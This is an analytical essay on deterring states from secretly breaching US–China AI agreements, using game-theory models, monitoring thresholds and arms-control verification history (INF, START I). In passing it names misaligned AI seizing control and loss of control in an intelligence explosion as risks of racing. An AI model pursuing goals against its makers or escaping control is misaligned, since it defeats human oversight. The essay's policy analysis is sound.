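# Mutual constraint and economic interdependence as safeguards against cheating on international AI agreements

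## What it means to defect from an AI agreement

An international AI agreement is a promise between governments to limit what they, and the companies under their authority, do with artificial intelligence. The stricter proposals cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any time, and compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training models stronger than the ones they already have. Each side declares its data centres, and inspectors from the other side check that the chips there only run existing models. Meanwhile, one government defects by putting several thousand undeclared chips into a building unknown to the inspectors, bringing in researchers from its companies, and continuing to train. Its rival sees only the declared sites and keeps its own programme idle. If the hidden work succeeds,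 the first government will have models nobody else can match, and its rival will have lost time it could have used to react.

A covert project is an AI programme hidden from the other parties' inspectors. Its sponsor hopes for breakout, an advance beyond the agreed limits fast enough to give a lasting advantage if nobody responds. Whether anybody can respond in time depends on the length of the response window, the time between the start of a breach and the point when a response would be too late.

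Two kinds of arrangement might keep a government from gaining by such a breach. Under mutual constraint, each party gives the others some power to detect, block or punish any breach it commits, for instance by admitting inspectors. Under interdependence, each party would lose something it values if the relationship ended, as trading partners would. Both change what a government can expect to gain or lose by cheating, so it helps to know exactly which behaviour counts as cheating and how a government would weigh those gains and losses.

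### What counts as defection

Strategic defection is a deliberate breach of an agreement by a government that expects to gain from it. A company that buys smuggled chips and trains a forbidden model without its government's knowledge may put its country in breach, but the government has not defected. The same is true if a provincial authority shelters an unregistered data centre because it wants the jobs. But if the central government learns of the data centre and leaves it running because it values the output, the government has defected, even though it never ordered anything. Inspectors will often struggle to tell these cases apart, because finding chips at a site is poor evidence of what the central government knew.

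A government may also sign in good faith and then lack the means to comply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and take up little space, so a state with a weak customs service and no sales records could miss many such clusters even if it tried to find them. Sanctions would punish that state for something it cannot correct, and helping it keep a chip register would probably do more good.

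Lawful withdrawal differs from defection because it is open. Many treaties let a party leave after giving notice, which gives the others time to respond. A covert defector stops complying without that warning. The difference shrinks if the notice period is short, or if the departing state has used its time in the agreement to prepare to leave. Agreements can also collapse without a secret breach. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, published on Astral Codex Ten, cites New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, which was suspended in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine and expired in 2026.

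A state that never joined an AI agreement cannot defect from it, because it made no promise. Scher and colleagues treat non-members and covert projects by member states as separate ways for the agreement to fail, and their main response to non-members is export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment. States can be expected to refuse to join when an agreement fails the participation condition, which requires that each state gain more from the agreement, after its costs, than from having no agreement.

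Defection is often secret but need not be. A government can announce that it is training again and dare the others to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better detection does nothing against open defection. For such cases they rely on enforcement, which begins with diplomacy and economic sanctions and can extend to disrupting the offender's AI development.

### The payoffs and two games

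A state that faces one rival has four possible outcomes, each with its own payoff. T is the payoff from an unanswered breach, in which the state cheats, its rival complies, and nobody stops it. C is the payoff from mutual compliance. R is the payoff from an open race, in which neither side holds back. S is the payoff from complying while the rival breaks out.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of failed cooperation, the payoffs are ordered T > C > R > S, with values of, for example, 4, 3, 2 and 0. If the rival complies, a government gets 4 by breaching and 3 by complying. If the rival breaches, the government gets 2 by breaching and 0 by complying. Breaching is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. The rival has the same incentive, so both breach and get 2 when they could have had 3. Signing an agreement doesn't change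 these payoffs. Both governments can sign sincerely, because they prefer mutual compliance (C) to mutual breach (R), and each still has a reason to cheat afterwards.

In the assurance game the two highest payoffs change places: C > T > R > S. Each side now prefers to comply if the other does, and breaches only out of fear that the other will. The game also goes by the name of stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Mutual compliance and an open race are both stable here, and trust decides between them. If p is the probability that the rival complies, complying is worth pC + (1 − p)S and breaching is worth pT + (1 − p)R. Complying is the better choice when

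p > (R − S) / [(R − S) + (C − T)].

If a government values mutual compliance at 5 (C), racing while its rival complies at 3 (T), mutual racing at 1 (R) and complying while its rival races at 0 (S), it should comply once it thinks its rival is more than about 33% likely to comply. If C falls to 3.2, that threshold rises to about 83%. If C stays at 5 but complying alone would be a national disaster (S = −10), the threshold is about 85%. A government can therefore sincerely prefer that both sides comply and still race, because it is not confident enough that its rival will comply.

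The two games require different treaties. In an assurance game, good inspection may be enough, because proof that its rival is complying gives a government reason to comply too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same proof gives it no reason to comply and shows only that a breach would earn it T, so an agreement needs something that changes the payoffs.

### Which game describes AI

People who see AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma usually expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this position before arguing against it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. On the racing view, AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, a nation's security depends on who that is, and some rival is already racing or will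 be. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay was reportedly read in US policy circles: "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage." If that is right, T (the payoff for cheating while the other side complies) is enormous, and S (the payoff for complying while the other side cheats) is close to the loss of independence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the racing view's numbers and revise them in stages. They warn that readers should rely only on the order of the numbers.

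| Stage of the argument | T | C | R | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racing view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| An open race is more dangerous than its supporters assume | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Arriving first may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline: T equals C |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the shared dangers | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |

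The argument for lowering R is that a race makes several catastrophes more likely, even for the winner. Misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers, might seize control. A small group might use an obedient system to take power, or a frightened rival might start a preventive war. Racing also weakens nuclear deterrence, for example if AI makes it possible to find hidden missile submarines. It leaves less time for safety research too. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

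T would be lower if no single step in capability gave dominance. A country may need to be many steps ahead, which is hard while rivals can steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Supporters of racing reply that a small lead could become huge in an intelligence explosion, where AI systems do AI research and each generation speeds up the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress makes it more likely that nobody, including the leader, stays in control.

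Their argument about the dangers of a race is stronger than their argument about the prize. When T equals C, breaching does as well as complying if the rival complies and better if the rival races, so a cautious government would keep racing. The game becomes an assurance game only when C rises from 3 to 5. That rise rests on a prediction that cooperation and deterrence will reduce the dangers, which an agreement riddled with cheating would not do. However, keeping S at 0 throughout understates their case. If the winner cannot dominate the loser, losing is less terrible, and a government needs less trust before it complies.

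The gain from a secret breach may be larger than the argument about open races implies. A rival that does not know about a covert project will not steal its models or sabotage its chips, and if that rival is keeping the agreement, it is not advancing either. But a covert project has to be small. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a government training on the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Better algorithms would shorten that time. The size of T depends heavily on how much a government can hide, which depends partly on how the treaty is designed.

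Governments' beliefs matter more here than the facts. A leader who thinks that superintelligence (AI far beyond humans at every cognitive task) would probably escape control sees little to gain from building it first, so T is low for that leader. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its plan imagined an extreme case in which both governments have an algorithm efficient enough to run in secret. The deal would then survive only if each government feared the technology enough not to use it, even knowing that the other could. The commenter called this "a significantly higher bar" than the belief in danger that a deal with inspections requires.

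Official statements suggest that neither government is close to that threshold. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither was worried enough to accept a halt. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the American technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had argued in 2025 that no real race was under way, citing low government investment and the free movement of researchers between countries. They added that talk of racing could persuade a rival to race, and Bessent's remark is an example of such talk.

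The same treaty might look like an assurance game to China and a prisoner's dilemma to the United States. Alexander notes that China, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie, while Scher and colleagues list giving up the American lead as a drawback of their own proposal. It is prudent for drafters to plan for the prisoner's dilemma. If that proves too pessimistic, the treaty will include some unnecessary inspections and penalties, but a treaty that relies on goodwill fails outright if the goodwill is missing.

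### Two specimen agreements

Two detailed proposals show what a government would be defecting from. Both center on the United States and China, but they differ in what they forbid and for how long.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose staff expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Their November 2025 draft agreement would halt large-scale training by forbidding runs above 10^24 FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, and the draft allows for narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

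The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable, though it acknowledges that such bans are normally a bad idea. It includes the ban because a halt on chips alone would make cheating easier every year. Each year, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to about a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, the hundredfold gap between the two thresholds closes in a little over four years, and a model that now requires a forbidden training run could then be trained in one that nobody monitors.

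An executive council of the United States and China would govern the agreement and could admit other powerful states. The coalition would try to bring in every country. The halt would have no set end date and could last for decades, until conditions such as a long record of success in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) allowed governments to lift it.

The AI Futures Project published its alternative, Plan A, on 9 July 2026. *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario, offered as a recommendation rather than a forecast, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it otherwise would have. Axios' *First look* (2026) described the aim as slowing superintelligence until the world is ready for it. In *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, each country declares its compute, and then the whole world pauses new training runs. After long negotiations,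 training resumes under a joint regime of "Total Research Transparency", in which developers publish how they train their models but customers' conversations stay private.

Plan A therefore allows AI progress but limits its speed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that its central rule is to prevent intelligence explosions. The United States and China raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, then pause in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts and use those systems for alignment research. The pause can continue indefinitely if the research fails. Every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain eventually joins, and each regulates its own companies while the others verify that it does. If the deal breaks down, the parties destroy the compute built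 since it began.

Alexander defends the shorter timetable partly because of the risk of defection. Arms control treaties tend to break down eventually, hidden projects keep advancing, and hardware improves until a few concealed machines are enough, so Alexander argues that a deal should achieve its purpose before then. Scher and colleagues see the same dangers but conclude that governments should prepare for a long halt and suppress the research that would undermine it, because nobody knows how long alignment will take. One drawback of publication under Plan A is that covert projects can also use whatever it reveals about efficient training.

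Another gap in Plan A, according to the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that it has no decision procedures. The essay calls the plan half a deal, with much detail on making compute visible and on each side's power to destroy the other's compute. If the parties have not settled who sets the ceiling, a government could train a stronger model and argue that it had breached nothing. The halt's fixed thresholds are cruder, but they make a training run of 10^25 FLOP a clear violation.

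Neither proposal is in force, and as of early December 2026 no agreement between the United States and China limits frontier AI development. The two countries' new dialogue covers model testing and serious incidents "without a commitment to slow AI development" (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). AsiaOne reported that the understanding Trump and Xi reached in November concerns human involvement in military decisions. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

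### What a safeguard can change

A government deciding whether to breach either agreement would consider four factors, and every safeguard against defection works by changing at least one of them.

Detection matters only if it comes while the other parties still have time to respond. Both proposals would locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory to make detection more likely.

The gain from an unanswered breach is the difference between T and C. The research ban in the halt agreement would keep this gain small because a covert project would have only old algorithms to use. Plan A relies on diffusion. If companies in several countries have reached the same level, a cheater starts with less of a lead.

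A party caught cheating can face penalties ranging from sanctions to the destruction of its data centres. These penalties deter cheating only if the other side would impose them despite some harm to itself.

The last factor is the value of staying in, which is C plus any benefits that only members receive. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Alexander describes Plan A as offering other countries data centres on their own territory and a share of future AI wealth. Large enough benefits can raise C above T and turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but only for a government that expects to lose them if it cheats.

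## How much detection is needed to deter cheating

A government considering a secret breach does not know whether inspectors will catch it. Let q be the probability that they catch it in time, while the other side can still respond. Suppose for now that the only penalty is the end of the agreement. A government that gets away with its breach receives T, and one that inspectors catch falls back into an open race and receives R. On average a breach is worth (1 − q)T + qR, while compliance is worth C. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

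q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

The numerator is what a successful breach would add to the payoff from complying, and the denominator is what the cheater loses if inspectors catch it. With T = 3.2, C = 2.5 and R = 1.0, q has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, so inspectors could miss two out of three breaches and still deter cheating. If T is 10, which is closer to the view that the winner of an AI race will dominate everyone else, q has to reach 83%. The threshold also rises when a race looks more tolerable. With T at 3.2, raising R from 1.0 to 1.8 increases the threshold from 32% to 50%.

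A heavier penalty lowers the threshold. A hostage, in the sense used here, is an asset (not a person) that a government places within its rival's reach and loses if it breaks its word. If the hostage is worth H, a government that inspectors catch ends up with R − H, and the condition becomes

q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R + H).

With T = 10, a hostage worth H = 6 lowers the required probability of detection from 83% to 50%. But hostages cannot replace detection. If inspectors had only a 10% chance of catching the breach in time, the hostage would have to be worth 66, or 44 times what the government gains by cooperating instead of racing (C − R = 1.5).

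A benefit that only members receive, and that they lose if inspectors catch them cheating, deters cheating just as well. If the benefit is worth B, a compliant government gets C + B, an undetected cheater gets T + B because it keeps the benefit, and a detected cheater gets R. The condition is the same as before with B in place of H, so a benefit worth 6 also brings q down to 50%.

A benefit makes the participation condition easier to meet because it raises the value of joining from 2.5 to 8.5, compared with 1.0 for having no agreement. A hostage adds nothing to the value of joining, since the most a government can hope for is to get its own asset back, and it could lose the asset to a false alarm. A state might therefore accept a benefit where it would refuse to give a hostage. But somebody has to supply the benefit, and a rival that gave up the benefit's full value of 6 would lose four times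 what it gains from cooperation. Benefits are therefore practical mainly when the supplier gives up much less than the receiver gains.

### Monitoring, time and cost

So far q has been a given number. In practice it depends on how hard inspectors look and how long they have. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models both, and makes the governments pay for the inspections. In the model, a leader and a follower are considering a joint pause in frontier AI development.

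The leader proposes a monitoring rate m, the number of findings per month that inspectors would make on average if one side were cheating. The follower accepts or refuses, and refusal means an open race. If it accepts, each government pays 27m in advance. Each then decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep the pause or advance in secret. If only one cheats, findings arrive at random at the rate m. Inspectors catch the breach within a response window of w months with probability

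q = 1 − e^(−mw).

After a timely finding, the government that complied chooses whether to restart its own programme or go on waiting.

The payoffs come from a few assumed quantities. Survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the technology is worth another 4, which the two share equally if both pause or both race. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. This gives:

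- C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Deterrence sets a lower bound on monitoring. Putting the expression for q into the basic condition and solving for m gives

m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w.

The logarithm is 0.383, so with a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032 findings per month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breach, but a 32% chance of finding it within 12 months is enough to deter cheating. Halving the window doubles the minimum m.

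Under the participation condition, a government will join only if C − 27m is at least R, so m cannot exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. This upper bound meets the lower bound when the window is 6.89 months long, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, monitoring strong enough to deter a breach costs more than either government gains from cooperation, so both would rather race.

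Deterrence relies on a credible threat to resume the race. A cheater fears discovery only because it expects its rival to restart and reduce its payoff from T to R. If the rival would rather go on waiting, discovery does not hurt the cheater, however good the inspections are. Restarting makes sense for the rival only when R is greater than S. In the example, a restart recovers a share of control worth 1.2, after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, while the extra spending and danger lower the rival's payoff by 0.8. Work on verification often leaves out the response to a violation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification and enforcement proposals, stops at detection and does not specify what response would deter violations.

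### Why the response window shrinks

If the follower breaches the agreement, the window lasts until its models catch up with the leader's paused ones, minus any time the leader needs to restart. The follower begins six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, because 81% of its early progress comes from diffusion (knowledge that spreads from the leader) and it has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

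During the pause neither country's models improve, but both countries keep building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Because of diminishing returns, quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed of research. A covert project that starts in month 24 therefore begins with the same models as one that starts on the first day, but with 16 times the compute and four times the research capacity. It catches up in less than half the time.

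| Month in which cheating starts | Months needed to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of cooperation after monitoring costs (open race = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspections could still deter a breach after that, but the governments would no longer agree to pay for them. A government that tracked only its capability lead would get no warning, because that lead would be the same as on the first day.

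How long cooperation remains supportable depends heavily on the example's assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation is supportable until month 31.8. The example stops there because a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the pause is due to end at month 36. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme, cooperation is supportable only until month 14.8, and if it needs two months, only until month 10.9. The limit is also month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of six.

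Governments can gain time by adding matched safety research to the agreement. Both countries commit to the same amount, and inspectors verify that they do it. In Gan's illustration, this cuts the probability of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. The governments then have less to gain from a breach and are willing to pay more for monitoring, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

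When rivals are closer together, there is less time to detect cheating before the follower catches up. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the baseline cost the agreement never starts. If two countries have equal models, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, so an agreement between them can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. Cooperation is supportable until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, but it is never supportable if a decisive lead takes six months.

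Plan A's scenario has a five-year pause, about three times as long as the 18.9 months in the main example. Slowing the growth of compute would be the most direct remedy. The chip tracking in both Plan A and the halt agreement would make it harder for a covert project to grow along with the rest of the country's compute. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses controls further up the supply chain. Only one company makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, at about $400 million each, so strictly overseeing that company or halting its production could restrain the entire industry.

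Faster detection would also help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that if verification works almost in real time, a breach has to achieve something decisive within hours. That applies only to chips that inspectors can monitor, and a covert project would try to use others.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also finds a limit on how slow detection can be, using a different model. In it, two firms can each keep their capabilities in step with safety research or race ahead of it. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, because companies keep new AI models internal before releasing them. A firm that cheats builds a lead during the lag and keeps it after the rival responds. When the danger from racing is moderate, restraint can last only if the lag is below a certain length. When the danger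 is low, restraint cannot last, however short the lag. The model concerns profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think its results might apply to the United States and China.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the dates illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how long a treaty would last. The dates are also sensitive to these values. With T = 10, the critical window grows from 6.89 months to about 32, and because only 12 months are available, the agreement fails on the first day. A hostage worth 6 cuts the window to about 12.5 months, still slightly more than the 12 available. A benefit worth 6 cuts it to 2.5 months, because it also raises how much a government is willing to pay for monitoring.

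*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between a frontrunner and a laggard, and also finds that a mutual pause holds in more cases when the winner's advantage is smaller. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence has a similar effect, since neither side can be sure that a sprint would succeed.

Greater fear of AI does not always make the agreement easier to keep. The scenario that Gan uses to calibrate the speed of AI progress has more severe risk figures than the main example. In that scenario, a race carries an 80% probability of catastrophe and a completed 36-month pause carries 2.3%. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart a race, so its threat to race is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation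 can be supported until month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion about high risk. In their model, when racing is dangerous enough, restraint can hold however long the lag, because a firm does better by keeping to the safe pace even if its rival never punishes it. Gan assumes that an unanswered breach is always tempting. Which view is right depends on whether a government that fears a race would also fear its own covert project. A government worried mainly about losing control of AI probably would, but one worried mainly about careless rivals might trust itself to proceed alone.

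The monitoring cost in Gan's model covers only resources. Inspections also expose secrets, which a government may value more than the inspectors' salaries. In the model, the agreement cannot start if the price per unit of monitoring rises from 27 to more than 47, so exposing secrets worth three quarters of the inspection bill would be enough to prevent it.

Catching up with a paused leader is also unlikely to be decisive. If the follower cheats from the first day and nobody responds for all 36 months, it overtakes the leader's paused models but then slows down because it has nobody left to learn from. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The follower benefits from cheating only if it can use its temporary lead before then. This helps explain why the AI Futures Project's estimate for a covert project,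 more than a decade, is so much longer than 12 months. That estimate is for reaching a decisive advantage, while Gan measures the time to catch up.

At the lowest monitoring rate that deters, a breach would still succeed 68% of the time. A rational government would not attempt it, because the 32% chance of returning to a race cancels the expected gain. But a leader who overestimates the project's secrecy, or values the prize more than the treaty's drafters assumed, might try anyway and would probably succeed. To hold the chance of success to 10%, the parties would need about 0.19 findings per month. Monitoring at that rate would reduce each party's payoff by 5.2, more than three times its gain from cooperation. At the highest monitoring rate both would accept, a breach at the start of the pause would still have a 51% chance of success.

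Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even after both governments have signed and paid, because a government that expects the other to cheat does best by cheating too. Monitoring has turned the prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game, where trust still matters. At the minimum rate, complying is as good as cheating only for a government that is certain its rival will comply. Extra monitoring reduces the trust required. If the parties raise q from 32% to 42%, a government should comply once it is about 52% confident that its rival will, and the agreement is still worth more to each than a race.

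Slow detection can make this bad equilibrium worse. In a second model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each decide when to stop development permanently. A firm that stops first falls behind until its rival notices and stops too. If detection is slow enough, both firms may race until disaster, even when both would have stopped if they could observe each other instantly. But faster detection does not always help. When the firms trust each other only moderately, it can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Detection must become faster still before stopping immediately is worthwhile again.

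### When information makes a race more dangerous

Inspectors who check a pause may also learn how capable the rival is, which can have a different effect from learning whether it complies. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology with no agreement between them. Each state starts with some research capability and chooses how much to invest in safety, which slows it down. The faster state is more likely to win. The winner then uses the technology, and if it has neglected safety, it may cause a disaster that harms both states equally. Losing is worse when the states are more hostile to each other.

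The danger depends on how much a small lead raises the chance of winning the race. When luck matters more than a small lead, cutting corners gains little and both states stay careful. Early work on the atomic bomb fits this pattern. Estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had become much more confident that a bomb was achievable, and the United States greatly increased its spending on building one relative to its spending on safety.

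Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which each state knows only its own capability with races in which both capabilities are public. Public information makes a race safer when it reveals a wide gap, because the state that is behind sees little point in cutting corners and the leader can be careful with little risk of losing. When it reveals a narrow gap, both states cut back on safety to get ahead. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness, or how much a lead in capability improves the chance of winning. In an example with high enmity, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, public information becomes more dangerous than private information at about the point where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. States that do not know their own capability are never in more danger than states that know only their own, since they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help.

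The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can intensify a race when the gap is wide. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, hoping the United States would give up competing. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly in response. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles, when it had 40 itself. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The space race shows that openness can also intensify a race, when the gap is narrow. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. The two countries turned out to be close, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases illustrate the model but are weak evidence for it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one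 example for each combination of secrecy and gap.

What inspectors reveal about capability would matter most if an AI agreement broke down. Two countries that had learned they were nearly level would resume racing with a strong reason to neglect safety. Gan's results suggest that nearly level countries also need the most monitoring to keep an agreement. Inspections that confirmed a pause without showing how capable the paused models were would reduce the danger that countries neglect safety if racing resumes. But each government would be less sure how long it had to respond, because catch-up time depends on the gap between the two countries' models.

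## What inspections between rivals have achieved

In practice, governments have to negotiate over which buildings a rival's inspectors may enter, whereas in Gan's model they can buy detection at a fixed price. The history of arms control shows how much access rivals have granted and what they gained from it.

In shared verification, the parties to an agreement inspect one another or jointly run the inspectorate. It is a form of mutual constraint, because each party opens its own sites in exchange for access to the other's. Spying needs no such consent. Part of it, which arms control treaties call "national technical means", uses systems such as satellites, radar stations and electronic surveillance from outside the other country's territory. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* notes that the United States and Russia would use these systems even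 without a treaty to check. Under self-reporting, a government declares what it has and nobody has the right to check. The large nuclear treaties since the 1980s have combined all three methods. Each side declares its weapons, and the other checks the declarations by satellite and by visiting the sites.

In the 1970s, American officials considered a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to offset it. They never expected certainty. The Reagan administration also wanted to catch minor violations, because it thought the United States would suffer politically if the Soviet Union seemed to break treaties at will.

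### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it was the first agreement of its kind with extensive verification, including on-site inspections. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones.

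Inspections continued for another ten years. In total, the United States carried out 540 and the other parties 311, according to Steven Steiner, the American representative on the treaty's commission, in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, gives a total of 1,391. That is exactly 540 more than Steiner's figures combined, so it may count the American inspections twice.

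The two governments took years to agree on this much access. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) describe two rounds of talks. In the first, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to American stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

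In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, negotiators asked for much less. Each country would permanently station inspectors at only one of the other's missile plants, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. Up to 30 inspectors lived outside each plant's gates and checked the vehicles that came out, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Because Votkinsk also made intercontinental missiles that the treaty allowed, American engineers devised a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

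The treaty nearly omitted resident monitoring, according to a former inspector's account in The American Conservative. The United States had demanded it when the Soviet Union wanted to keep some SS-20 missiles, which came from Votkinsk, but dropped the demand when Soviet leaders agreed to give up every SS-20. It renewed the demand in November 1987, weeks before the signing, after the Soviet Union disclosed new information about an intercontinental missile.

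All INF inspections stopped on 31 May 2001, as the treaty required. The Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* reported that both countries could still check compliance by satellite and other national means. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) see the fixed end date as a way to limit how much each side learned about the other's forces.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range forbidden by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it. The United States withdrew in 2019, and the treaty collapsed.

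The breach came when neither side had inspectors on the ground, but extending the inspections might not have prevented it. They had concentrated on declared sites and two plants, and the American negotiators understood that the Soviet Union could conceal some violations from inspectors. Enforcement was a bigger problem than detection, because the United States found the missile by its own means and then spent five years failing to change Russian behaviour. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The delay did not decide the nuclear balance, but in Gan's main example a government has at most 12 months to respond to an AI breach.

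### START I

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), in force from December 1994 to December 2009, limited each side to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. A single missile would prove a breach of a total ban, but under a cap, an inspector who sees a missile has to know whether the other side has already counted it.

The treaty's 12 types of on-site inspection addressed different parts of that problem.

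| Type of inspection | How often | What inspectors checked |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Once at each declared site, 45–165 days after entry into force | The first declarations of weapons |
| New facility | Within 60 days of notification | Declarations about new sites |
| Data update; suspect site | 15 a year between them | Updated declarations; sites where restricted activity might be taking place |
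| Re-entry vehicle | 10 a year | Whether a missile carried more warheads than the treaty attributed to it |
| Formerly declared facility | 3 a year | Whether closed sites had returned to use |
| After an exercise | Depended on the number of exercises | Whether extra mobile missiles had come back to base |
| Conversion or elimination; close-out | As needed | Whether weapons and sites were really out of service |
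| Three kinds of exhibition | Near the start of the treaty | Technical features, such as those separating nuclear-armed bombers from others |

The three annual quotas add up to the 28 short-notice inspections a year that the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* counts.

Intercontinental missiles on trucks and trains worried American officials most, because satellites could lose track of them. START I required each of these missiles to be tracked from manufacture to destruction. Resident inspectors counted it as it left the assembly plant, and its serial number went into a shared database. The country that owned it gave at least 24 hours' notice before moving it to another site and confirmed its arrival within 48 hours. When it returned from an exercise, inspectors could check its serial number. The country had to destroy the missile by an agreed procedure when retiring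 it.

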